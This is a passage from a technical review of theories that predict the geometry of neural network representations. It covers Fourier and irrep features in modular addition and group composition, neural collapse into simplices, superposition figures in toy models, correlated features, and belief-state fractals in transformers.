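to the score of each candidate answer c. The lists u and v hold the unit's input weights for the first and second number, and w holds its output weights. Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves, and a random list contains every frequency. A derivation has to explain why training leaves only one frequency in each unit.

### Why each unit settles on one frequency

The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that while the weights are small, lowering this loss amounts to raising the average margin. A question's margin is the score of the right answer minus the average score of all p answers.

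For a single unit, the terms u[a]² and v[b]² don't affect the average margin, because over all questions they raise the right answer by no more than the others. Only the product u[a] v[b] w[a + b] matters. If we write the three lists as waves and add up this product over all questions, waves of different frequencies cancel, and the unit's average margin is proportional to

A₁B₁C₁ cos D₁ + A₂B₂C₂ cos D₂ + … , with one term per frequency

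Here Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ are the heights of the waves with frequency k in u, v and w. Dₖ is the phase mismatch, the shift of the wave in u plus the shift in v minus the shift in w. Each term is largest when the mismatch is zero, which is the rule Gromov used to set his weights.

The formula also gives a higher total when a unit uses a single frequency. Suppose the squared heights in each list must add up to 1. A unit with all its weight on one frequency has a total of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weight evenly between two frequencies, each height is 0.71 and each product is 0.35, so the total is 0.71. With five frequencies, the total falls to 0.45.

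Morwani and colleagues had earlier used the margin to find the best solution. They proved that the best network of squaring units uses every frequency when the size of the weights is limited by a penalty that He and colleagues call non-standard. This penalty cubes the length of each unit's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay squares it. Cubing suits these units because doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies both its output and the penalty by eight. The theorem describes only the best weights, so it doesn't give the order of learning or guarantee that ordinary training finds those weights.

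### When each frequency appears

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derived an order and a timetable. They start with weights close to zero and use the squared error as the loss. At any moment, most units are dormant, which means that their weights are too small to affect the output. The utility of a dormant unit measures how well its output matches the error that the active units leave:

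U = average over all questions of (unit's output · remaining error)

Gradient descent turns each dormant unit's weight vector towards higher utility and lengthens it. For squaring units, the direction changes at a rate proportional to the vector's length, and the length grows at a rate proportional to the square of the length. At a length of 0.01, the direction therefore changes about a hundred times faster than the length, so the unit can settle on a frequency before it has any visible effect. Once the unit grows enough to become active, the active units jointly minimize the loss, which leaves a new error for the dormant units to match. The loss stays flat while dormant units turn and drops when one becomes active, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

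The order in which the network learns the frequencies depends on how the experimenter encodes the numbers. Kunin and colleagues encode 0 as a list x of p values and each other number a as the same list shifted by a places. Given the lists for a and b, the network has to output the list for a + b. If sₖ is the strength of frequency k in x, the highest utility a unit can reach with that frequency is proportional to sₖ³. The network learns the strongest frequency first. Each new frequency lowers the loss by sₖ²/p, and the earliest time at which it can appear is proportional to 1/sₖ³.

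They tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a list x made of three waves. Their formulas give the values below. Time is measured from the start of training, in units of the first frequency's earliest time.

| Frequency | Strength | Loss before | Loss after | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

The times are lower bounds, because the calculation assumes that units reach the right direction immediately. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order. When Kunin and colleagues ran their two-step procedure numerically from the same starting weights, its curves were close to those of real training.

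This is a prediction in the strict sense, since one can choose a new list x, write down the predicted order and then train the network. But it doesn't cover the case that made modular addition famous. Most earlier networks, including the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, received each number as a one-hot list, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a list contains every frequency with the same strength, so the theory predicts a tie and can't explain why Nanda's network used five particular frequencies out of 56.

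### Which frequency a unit ends up with

When the encoding favours no frequency, the random starting weights have to decide. He and colleagues worked this out for a network in which both numbers share the same input weights. A frequency in a unit then has an input height α, an output height β and a phase mismatch D, which is twice the input shift minus the output shift. While the weights are small, these change as follows:

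dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

These equations contain no other frequency or unit, so all the frequencies grow at the same time without affecting each other. The heights grow faster as the mismatch shrinks towards zero and as the heights themselves increase.

A small head start therefore becomes decisive. Suppose that two frequencies in a unit are both aligned, with output heights of 0.010 and 0.011, and that each input height is √2 times the output height (a ratio the equations preserve). When the larger output height reaches 1, the smaller is only 0.099, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. The equations are no longer accurate at a height of 1, but the outcome is clear well before then. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal heights, the one with the smallest mismatch wins.

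The main experiment trained 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and its output shift was twice its input shift, as the equations require. All 11 possible frequencies appeared in the network. Morwani and colleagues had derived that an optimal network uses every frequency, but in a wide network this also follows from each unit getting its frequency at random.

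The claim about which frequency becomes dominant in a unit needs to be tested unit by unit. He and colleagues illustrate it with the history of one unit and a map of how large a frequency grows from different starting values. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-unit network and a small-weight approximation of it to add modulo 7, starting both from the same weights. About half of the network's units developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those the same frequency became dominant in the approximation. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three frequencies. The result is encouraging, but it rests on about 25 units and a very small modulus.

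The lottery conflicts with a theorem by Kunin and colleagues, which states that a dormant unit's utility has no local maximum except at the strongest frequency, so almost every unit should end up there. The theorem appears to be too strong. In their example with strengths of 10 and 5, if the best utility at the stronger frequency is scaled to 1, a unit wholly on the weaker frequency has a utility of 0.125. Moving 1% of its squared weight to the stronger frequency loses about 0.002 of utility from the weaker frequency and gains only 0.001 from the stronger one, so small steps leave the unit where it is. The predicted order should still hold, because units on the strongest frequency still grow fastest.

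He and colleagues also derive the whole network's output once its units' shifts are spread evenly over all angles. The score has its highest peak at the right answer and, when a and b differ, two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 3 and 1. Training only has to make the weights large enough for the difference in height to be decisive.

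### From frequencies to irreps

For groups other than rings, a unit can mix irreps instead of frequencies, and each irrep has a matrix of coefficients. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that training still selects a single irrep for each unit. Their network again has squaring units, but with separate input weights for the left and right elements, since order can matter in a group. They first train the directions of the weight vectors while keeping their lengths fixed, then adjust the size of each unit's output.

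According to the theorem, with probability one over the random start, each unit converges to one irrep (together with its complex conjugate, which real-valued weights require). This is never the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every element. The proof treats training as a climb on an energy surface and classifies every point where the climb could stop. Any such point without the predicted structure is either a saddle, from which some direction still leads upwards, or a point that training reaches from almost no starting position.

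The theorem also describes how a unit uses its irrep. If the irrep uses 4 × 4 matrices, each of the unit's three lists of weights has 16 coefficients. After training, these coefficients form a matrix of rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row, so eight numbers are enough to specify it. This seems to fit the ordered pairs of vectors that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks, although the theorem doesn't determine which vectors a unit will use. The three coefficient matrices are also aligned, in that the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For a ring, this condition reduces to zero phase mismatch.

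The convergence in this theorem holds in the limit of unlimited training time, but for a simplified loss that is accurate only while the scores are small. He and colleagues prove that real training stays close to the simplified version over any fixed period if the outputs are scaled down enough. Their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, so it doesn't show that real training converges to the same limit.

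For groups in which order doesn't matter, they also derive that every nontrivial irrep is equally likely to win. When they trained 1,024 units on a group that combines addition modulo 3 with addition modulo 5, the units divided almost evenly among the frequencies.

Kunin's group extended its timetable to other groups as well. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) train networks to combine a sequence of k elements. The irrep that a network learns next is the one with the highest value of

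s^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

where s is the strength of the irrep in the encoding, n is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 if the irrep equals its own complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. With a one-hot encoding every strength is 1, so irreps with small matrices come first. In S5, the sign irrep scores 1 and the irreps with 4 × 4 matrices score 0.5 when k = 2. When k = 5, the scores are 1 and 0.06.

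Marchetti and colleagues argue that this explains why Chughtai and colleagues, who combined only pairs, couldn't detect a clear order. That is plausible, but the formula gives the same score to both of S5's irreps with 4 × 4 matrices, so, unlike the unit counts of Wu and colleagues, it can't explain why networks learn the standard one more often.

In simulations with pairs, networks learned irreps one at a time in the predicted order, on both commutative and noncommutative groups. Marchetti and colleagues could choose encodings for these runs that separate the irreps clearly. They also derived how many hidden units a two-layer network needs to learn a ring of size m perfectly from sequences of length k. The number is (k + 1) 2^(k−1) times m/2, with m/2 rounded down. A ring of ten elements needs 30 units for pairs and 480 for sequences of five. The losses in 2,205 training runs, covering 21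 ring sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths, were consistent with the formula.

### Deriving the basis from the data

All these calculations begin by splitting the weights into waves or irreps. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes part of the answer, because someone who didn't already know about the waves would have no reason to choose them. They start from statistics of the training data instead.

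Their first step is to expand the gradient for small weights and see which statistics it contains. The simplest is the probability of each answer given the first number. In modular addition all answers are equally likely whatever the first number is, so this statistic carries no information and its terms drop out. The leading term that remains depends on the joint probability of the second number and the answer, given the first number:

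Φₓ(y, z) = 1/p if z = x + y modulo p, and 0 otherwise

For each x, this table describes a shift by x places around a ring. All shifts have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier modes, for the same reason as in the compass example. If we write the weights in terms of these eigenvectors, the equations separate into one small system per frequency. Apart from a weight decay term, they have the same form as the equations of He and colleagues, but here the waves follow from the data.

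The derivation predicts that learning depends on the curvature of the activation function at zero, because the first-order terms vanish. Tanh has no curvature there, and tanh networks generalised poorly, as predicted, while networks with squaring units did well. ReLU networks also did well, although the expansion doesn't apply to them because ReLU has a kink at zero.

To check the approximation itself, Wang and colleagues compared the predicted direction of the gradient with its actual direction in networks that learned addition modulo 113. The cosine of the angle between the two was about 0.9. That is close for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would have a cosine near zero.

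In this account, weight decay acts as a threshold. It pulls every unit towards zero, and only units in which some frequency grows fast enough survive. The experiments used 80% of all pairs for training and assigned random answers to a tenth of those training pairs. Each of the four strengths of weight decay led to a different outcome.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
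|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | None correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly all correct |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Nearly all correct |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

The same statistics explain why, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reported, the loss falls faster early in training on randomly labelled pairs than on correct ones. Two examples reinforce each other if they share both an input number and an answer. Two correct sums never do. For example, 4 + 5 and 4 + 6 share an input number but have different answers. A random label, however, can match the label of another pair that contains the same number. When a tenth of the labels are random, a randomly labelled pair has about two such partners on average, and a correct pair has 0.2. The explanation came after the observation, but the count requires no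 fitted constants.

As a prediction for another task, Wang and colleagues calculated the shared eigenvectors for XOR on the numbers from 0 to 63, which compares two numbers bit by bit. These are patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. For two-bit numbers there are four:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| First bit | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second bit | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
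| Both bits | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

After training, the units with large weights had concentrated on single patterns from this basis, and each unit's input and output weights used the same pattern. Group theory predicts this too, since these patterns are the irreps of the XOR group. The data-based method would have an advantage over group theory on a task that isn't a group operation but whose tables still share eigenvectors. Irrep theory also applies to groups such as S5, where order matters, but the data-based method can't separate the equations in this way because the tables for different elements have no complete set of shared eigenvectors.

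An older argument doesn't depend on the data or the path of training. According to He and colleagues' work on groups, *Harmonics of Learning* (2024), by Marchetti and a different group of coauthors, shows that if a network's output is invariant under a finite group, that invariance can force its weights to contain the group's Fourier transform. Because this kind of argument holds for any path training might take, it can't be used to predict which frequency appears first or how long it takes to appear.

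### Two layers, small weights and all the data

The derivations of training all analyse networks with a single hidden layer that start with small weights or small outputs, and they all replace the steps of gradient descent with a continuous flow. Their central results also assume that the network trains on every possible question. Each derivation also makes simplifications that the others don't share.

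| Derivation | Loss | Further simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error | Units with the same frequency become active together |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Squared error | Units keep their irrep once they are active |
| He and colleagues, modular addition | Cross-entropy | In the main theorems, each unit starts with a single frequency |
| He and colleagues, groups | Cross-entropy, simplified for small scores | Directions train first and sizes afterwards |
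| Wang and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Only the leading terms of the gradient count |

Squaring seems to be one of the safer assumptions. After training their ReLU network to add modulo 23, He and colleagues replaced the activation function without changing any weights. The network still answered every question correctly with absolute values or squares, but with cubes its accuracy fell to 3.6%, about the level of guessing. The network depends on the even part of the function, which treats x and −x alike, and both ReLU and squaring have an even part. The exact waveform is less certain, since cosines fit the weights of these ReLU units almost perfectly, whereas *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports square waves.

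Grokking, the delayed generalisation that first drew attention to the task, cannot occur when a network trains on every pair, because there are no unseen pairs. He et al. studied it separately, using 75% of the pairs and strong weight decay. The network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and then memorised the rest. At that stage each unit still contained several frequencies, and weight decay later removed all but the strongest. This account is an interpretation of measurements taken during training, not a theorem.

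The largest gap concerns depth. Marchetti and colleagues show by construction that a recurrent network can combine a sequence one element at a time, with a width that doesn't grow with the sequence's length, and that a deeper network can combine neighbouring elements in parallel. They don't prove that training finds either solution, but they did train recurrent networks on a group made of two rings, which amounts to path integration on a small floor whose opposite edges join. These networks learned one irrep at a time, and the connections from one step to the next came to link mostly units that shared an irrep.

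## What shapes does theory predict for separate categories and for crowded features?

The numbers in modular addition have a group structure, from which the theories derive wave-shaped representations. Many things that networks represent have no such structure. In an image classifier, for example, "cat" and "lorry" are just two different labels. Regular shapes also appear in the representations of such items, and theory derives them from the need to keep items apart when space is limited.

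### Classes at equal angles

The last layer of a classifier represents each image as a vector h. Every class k has a readout vector wₖ and a bias bₖ, and the class with the highest score wₖ·h + bₖ wins. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers of three types on seven datasets, each with equally many examples per class. They kept training long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

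1. The vectors of all training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The K class means, measured from their common average, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two.
3. Each readout vector came to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

With four classes, the class means form a regular tetrahedron. Its corners can lie at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each vector has a squared length of 3 and any two have an inner product of −1, so the cosine is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5 degrees. Four vectors can't all be separated by larger angles than this. If they have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, their sum has a squared length of 4 + 12c, which can't be negative, so c is at least −1/3. The same argument gives a minimum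 cosine of −1/(K − 1) for K classes, whose means then form a regular simplex.

The cosines approached the predicted value for all three types of network and on all seven datasets. But matching this value is weak evidence when there are many classes. For 1,000 classes the predicted value is −0.001, and random directions in a layer of 2,000 units typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. The shrinking differences among the cosines are better evidence. Papyan and colleagues also prove that the last two of the four changes follow from the first two if the readout weights are the best ones for the given features, so the four changes are not independent findings.

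### Why equal angles minimise the loss

Most explanations leave out the network below the last layer. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) treats each training image's vector as a free variable that training can move anywhere. This is a reasonable approximation for a network with far more parameters than it needs to fit its training data.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, give a short proof for the case in which each class has one vector xₖ of length 1, which serves as both class mean and readout vector. The cross-entropy loss for class k is then

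log(1 + Σⱼ exp((xⱼ·xₖ − 1)/τ)), summed over all other classes j

where the constant τ, called the temperature, sets the scale of the scores. The inner products between different classes add up to the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, minus K. This total is lowest when the vectors sum to zero. For a given total, a sum of exponentials is smallest when all its exponents are equal. The best arrangement therefore has vectors that sum to zero and equal inner products, which makes it a simplex.

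For four classes, we can compare the tetrahedron with two other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cosines with the other three | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four perpendicular directions | 0, 0, 0 | 0.74 | 0.000136 |
| Square | 0, 0, −1 | 0.63 | 0.000091 |
| Tetrahedron | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 0.58 | 0.000005 |

The square has the same total as the tetrahedron but divides it unevenly. Lengthening the vectors has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the tetrahedron's relative advantage grows as training increases the scores.

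This calculation doesn't depend on the images or the architecture, so it explains why such different networks end up with the same shape but can't predict what happens with new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse doesn't hold on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set was associated with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues had presented better generalisation as a benefit of the late phase. In their results, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points during that phase but fell in 3 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset.

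### Unequal classes and large vocabularies

Researchers observed the simplex before theory explained it, but theory has also predicted an effect that was confirmed afterward. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar simplified problem and proved that its solutions form a simplex when all classes have the same number of examples. For unequal classes, the analysis predicted "minority collapse", in which the readout vectors of the rare classes merge once the imbalance is large enough, so the network can no longer tell these classes apart. Fang and colleagues then confirmed the effect in experiments.

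A simplex of K equally spaced vectors spans K − 1 dimensions, so a layer with d dimensions can fit at most d + 1 vectors in a simplex. Alcala and colleagues worked out what replaces the simplex for d + 2 to 2d classes. At very low temperatures, the best arrangements have no two vectors less than 90 degrees apart. Among these, the arrangements with the lowest loss consist of smaller simplices in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Six classes in four dimensions, for instance, can form a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite vectors, or two triangles. The tetrahedron and pair have lower loss at low temperatures because they have only 8 pairs of classes at right angles, compared with 9 for the triangles. At high temperatures, the triangles have lower loss. The shape here therefore depends on temperature as well as the task and the number of dimensions.

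With more than 2d classes, some angles must be acute. Jiang, Qu and colleagues show in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the best arrangement maximizes the smallest margin between any class and the rest. According to *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023), Lu and Steinerberger proved that the classes spread uniformly over a sphere as their number approaches infinity.

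Language models are far into this range. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so every token in the vocabulary is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) measured 230 small language models they had trained on simple children's stories. The models had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens were much more common than others, the same words could precede different tokens, and training lasted at most ten passes through the data.

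In larger models with more training, the vectors for each token varied less and the class means spread more evenly over the sphere. The average overlap between class means fell to about 0.001, but the overlaps became less equal, which suggests they were concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. The readout vectors did not align with the class means. So only the looser prediction of an even spread holds in language models. The theory treats all classes as interchangeable, but some tokens, such as "cat" and "dog", follow similar words.

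### More features than dimensions

An image belongs to one class, but it can have several features at once, such as fur, ears and a window in the background. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to study what happens when there are more features than dimensions. The input x lists n features, which the network compresses into m dimensions and then tries to restore:

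h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Every other feature j contributes (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ to the restored value of feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

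With the ReLU, the network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is on, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8. The first output is 0.8 and the second would be −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both are correct. If the second feature is also on, with value 0.6, then h = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the outputs are 0.2 and 0. The arrangement fails only when both features are on, which is rare if they are sparse.

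If each feature is on with probability p = 1 − S, the opposite pair has an average loss of p²/3. Storing one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance that a feature is on | Loss when storing one feature | Loss with an opposite pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The pair becomes better when p falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of such arrangements across many sparsities and importances, and trained networks on the same settings. In both the loss comparison and the trained networks, the solution changed abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

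### From pairs to pentagons

The network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, and it stored only the two most important when all features were always on. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To see how much room each feature took up, they calculated its dimensionality:

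Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. In a triangle, each feature has a cosine of −1/2 with the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is two dimensions divided among three features. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a particular figure.

| Figure | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Any acute angles? |
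|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like figure with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

The first three figures are the simplices of neural collapse. Their inner products are all negative, so the ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is on. In a pentagon, neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.31, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress the resulting false signals.

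As sparsity increased, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range. The geometry that Alcala and colleagues use suggests an explanation. At most 2d vectors fit into d dimensions without any two forming an acute angle, and opposite pairs reach that limit. Storing more features causes positive interference, which is worth accepting only when features are very sparse.

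The larger networks also combined several shapes in perpendicular subspaces, as in the theory for 2d classes. For example, when five features shared three dimensions, three formed a triangle and the other two pointed in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it.

Elhage and colleagues found these figures by training networks, and thought the figures were probably partly specific to their toy model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later supplied a proof by analysing the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on the order of the features. If the features use all the available dimensions, each feature must lie in a single eigenspace of this matrix, a subspace that the matrix stretches evenly. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. The possible figures within an eigenspace then form a discrete list, which includes the simplices, polygons and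 antiprisms already observed.

A list of possible figures isn't enough to predict which one a particular network will form. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent often got stuck in a suboptimal figure. To get clean results in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. The figures also depend on the features being alike. When one of five features was about 2.5 times as sparse as the others, the best solution changed from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite features, and the network dropped the fifth feature.

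### Correlated features

In most of these experiments the features were independent, but real features are not. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that superposition therefore leaves out something important. (An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a tool for finding feature directions in a trained network.) If features only had to avoid interfering with each other, any nearly perpendicular set of directions would do. But in language models, the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and features with related meanings lie close together. The post argues that rearranging the same features would make a network's activity less informative and less useful to the network.

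Elhage and colleagues had already tested simple correlations between features. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With still less room, they merged into one direction, their principal component. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how correlations between features can make interference useful. Suppose two features always have equal values, and each is stored with weight 0.71 in one shared dimension. If both features are 1, the hidden value h is 1.41 and both outputs are 1. Half of each output comes from the other feature, so removing the interference would make the outputs less accurate. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas storing the features in separate dimensions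 with weight 1 each would take 2. More generally, storing d features in m dimensions this way takes a total squared weight of about m instead of d, so weight decay favours it.

The first test used a network with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay on a circle. From six dimensions upwards they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they became perpendicular. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can fit all 12 features as opposite pairs, with one pair per dimension.

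Prieto and colleagues then used real text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", occurred in a Wikipedia passage. Although the network had a ReLU, its vectors for the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). "Christmas" lay near "December", so when "December" was present, it helped the network restore "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

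This partly answers Apollo Research's objection, since correlations and a shortage of space can produce both ordered circles and clusters of related words. But the prediction is exact only for a network without the ReLU, where the principal components give the best solution. With the ReLU, one network can arrange different groups of words in different ways. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each arrangement occurs, so knowing the correlations and the layer size isn't yet enough to predict the shape.

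Correlations can't explain every circle either. In modular addition, every pair of numbers occurs once, so no two numbers are correlated. Prieto and colleagues say that such a network encodes a value, such as the sine of an angle, because its computation uses that value. They also trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, again without correlations between cities. Two directions in the cities' vectors encoded the cities' coordinates. Keeping only those two directions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those two lowered it to 22.4%.

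## Can the geometry be computed from the process that generates the data?

In the superposition experiments, researchers chose the features and gave the network a list of their values. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens and learns to predict the next one, so researchers first have to work out which features are worth representing. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) derives these features from the process that generates the tokens. If researchers know that process, they can compute the geometry before they train the network.

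### Beliefs about a hidden state

The process in this theory is a hidden Markov model. At each step it emits a token and moves among a few hidden states, with fixed probabilities. An optimal predictor receives only the tokens, and from them it computes the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are the belief state, which contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones.

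Suppose a process has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State 1 emits the token A with probability 0.8 and state 2 emits it with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit B. Before any token, the belief is (0.5, 0.5). When an A arrives, we multiply each probability by that state's chance of emitting A, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and divide by their sum to get (0.8, 0.2). Then the state may change, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the belief is (0.74, 0.26). The table shows the probability of state 1 through two more tokens.

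| Token | Before the token | After seeing it | After the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| B | 0.835 | 0.559 | 0.547 |

The order of the tokens matters because recent tokens carry more information about the current state. The sequence A, B, A leads to a belief of 0.702, while B, A, A leads to 0.772. The eight possible sequences of three tokens give eight points on a line between 0 and 1. With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. With four, they lie in a tetrahedron.

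In general, let η be the current belief, written as a row of numbers, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits token x and moves to state j. Then

new belief = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Applying this formula to every possible sequence gives the belief-state geometry, the full set of points that an ideal predictor can reach.

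### A fractal in a triangle

Shai and colleagues tested the prediction on Mess3, a process similar to the example but with three states and three tokens. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9. The process then emits the current state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. If the first token is A, the belief moves from the centre of the triangle to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Each token moves the whole set of possible beliefs towards one corner, and repeating these moves in every order produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

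They trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3 sequences of ten tokens. Then they ran every possible sequence through it and recorded the residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to. For each recorded vector a they knew the correct belief b, and they used linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c that make Wa + c as close to b as possible. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

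A flexible enough map could produce a fractal from any data, so the fit needed controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the target was still the same fractal, but the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit's error fell along with the network's loss.

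This is a prediction in the strong sense, since the shape is computed from the process alone. The linear map has only 195 adjustable numbers, compared with 59,049 full-length sequences, and it can stretch or tilt a cloud of points but can't add fine structure. Because the map can stretch and tilt, however, the fit doesn't test distances and angles. The regression would still find the fractal if the triangle were badly squashed in the network, or if most of the network's activity represented something else.

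### Must a network represent more than the next token needs?

Mess3 can't show whether a network tracks beliefs about the state of the process or only next-token probabilities, because both would produce the same fractal. Each token's probability is a weighted sum of the state probabilities, and with three states and three tokens, we can recover the state probabilities from the token probabilities. The two-state example has the same weakness, because the chance of an A is always 0.2 + 0.6 × (probability of state 1).

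Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that repeats two random bits followed by their XOR. The first random bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the third, so a good predictor has to keep track of it. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.95. They matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31.

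However, no single layer contained this geometry. It appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers into one long vector. They point out that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, but this doesn't explain why the earlier layers also lacked the full geometry.

The theoretical argument is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network's state is its only memory, so once the state loses a distinction that matters later, the network can't recover it. A transformer can still attend to the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis.

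Good prediction does not require a linear encoding. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a linear encoding would be convenient because the probability of any future observation is a linear function of the belief state. But a transformer's output scores correspond to the logarithms of probabilities, which are not linear in the belief. So although experiments show that training leads to a linear encoding, the theory of optimal prediction doesn't explain why.

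### What one layer of attention can compute

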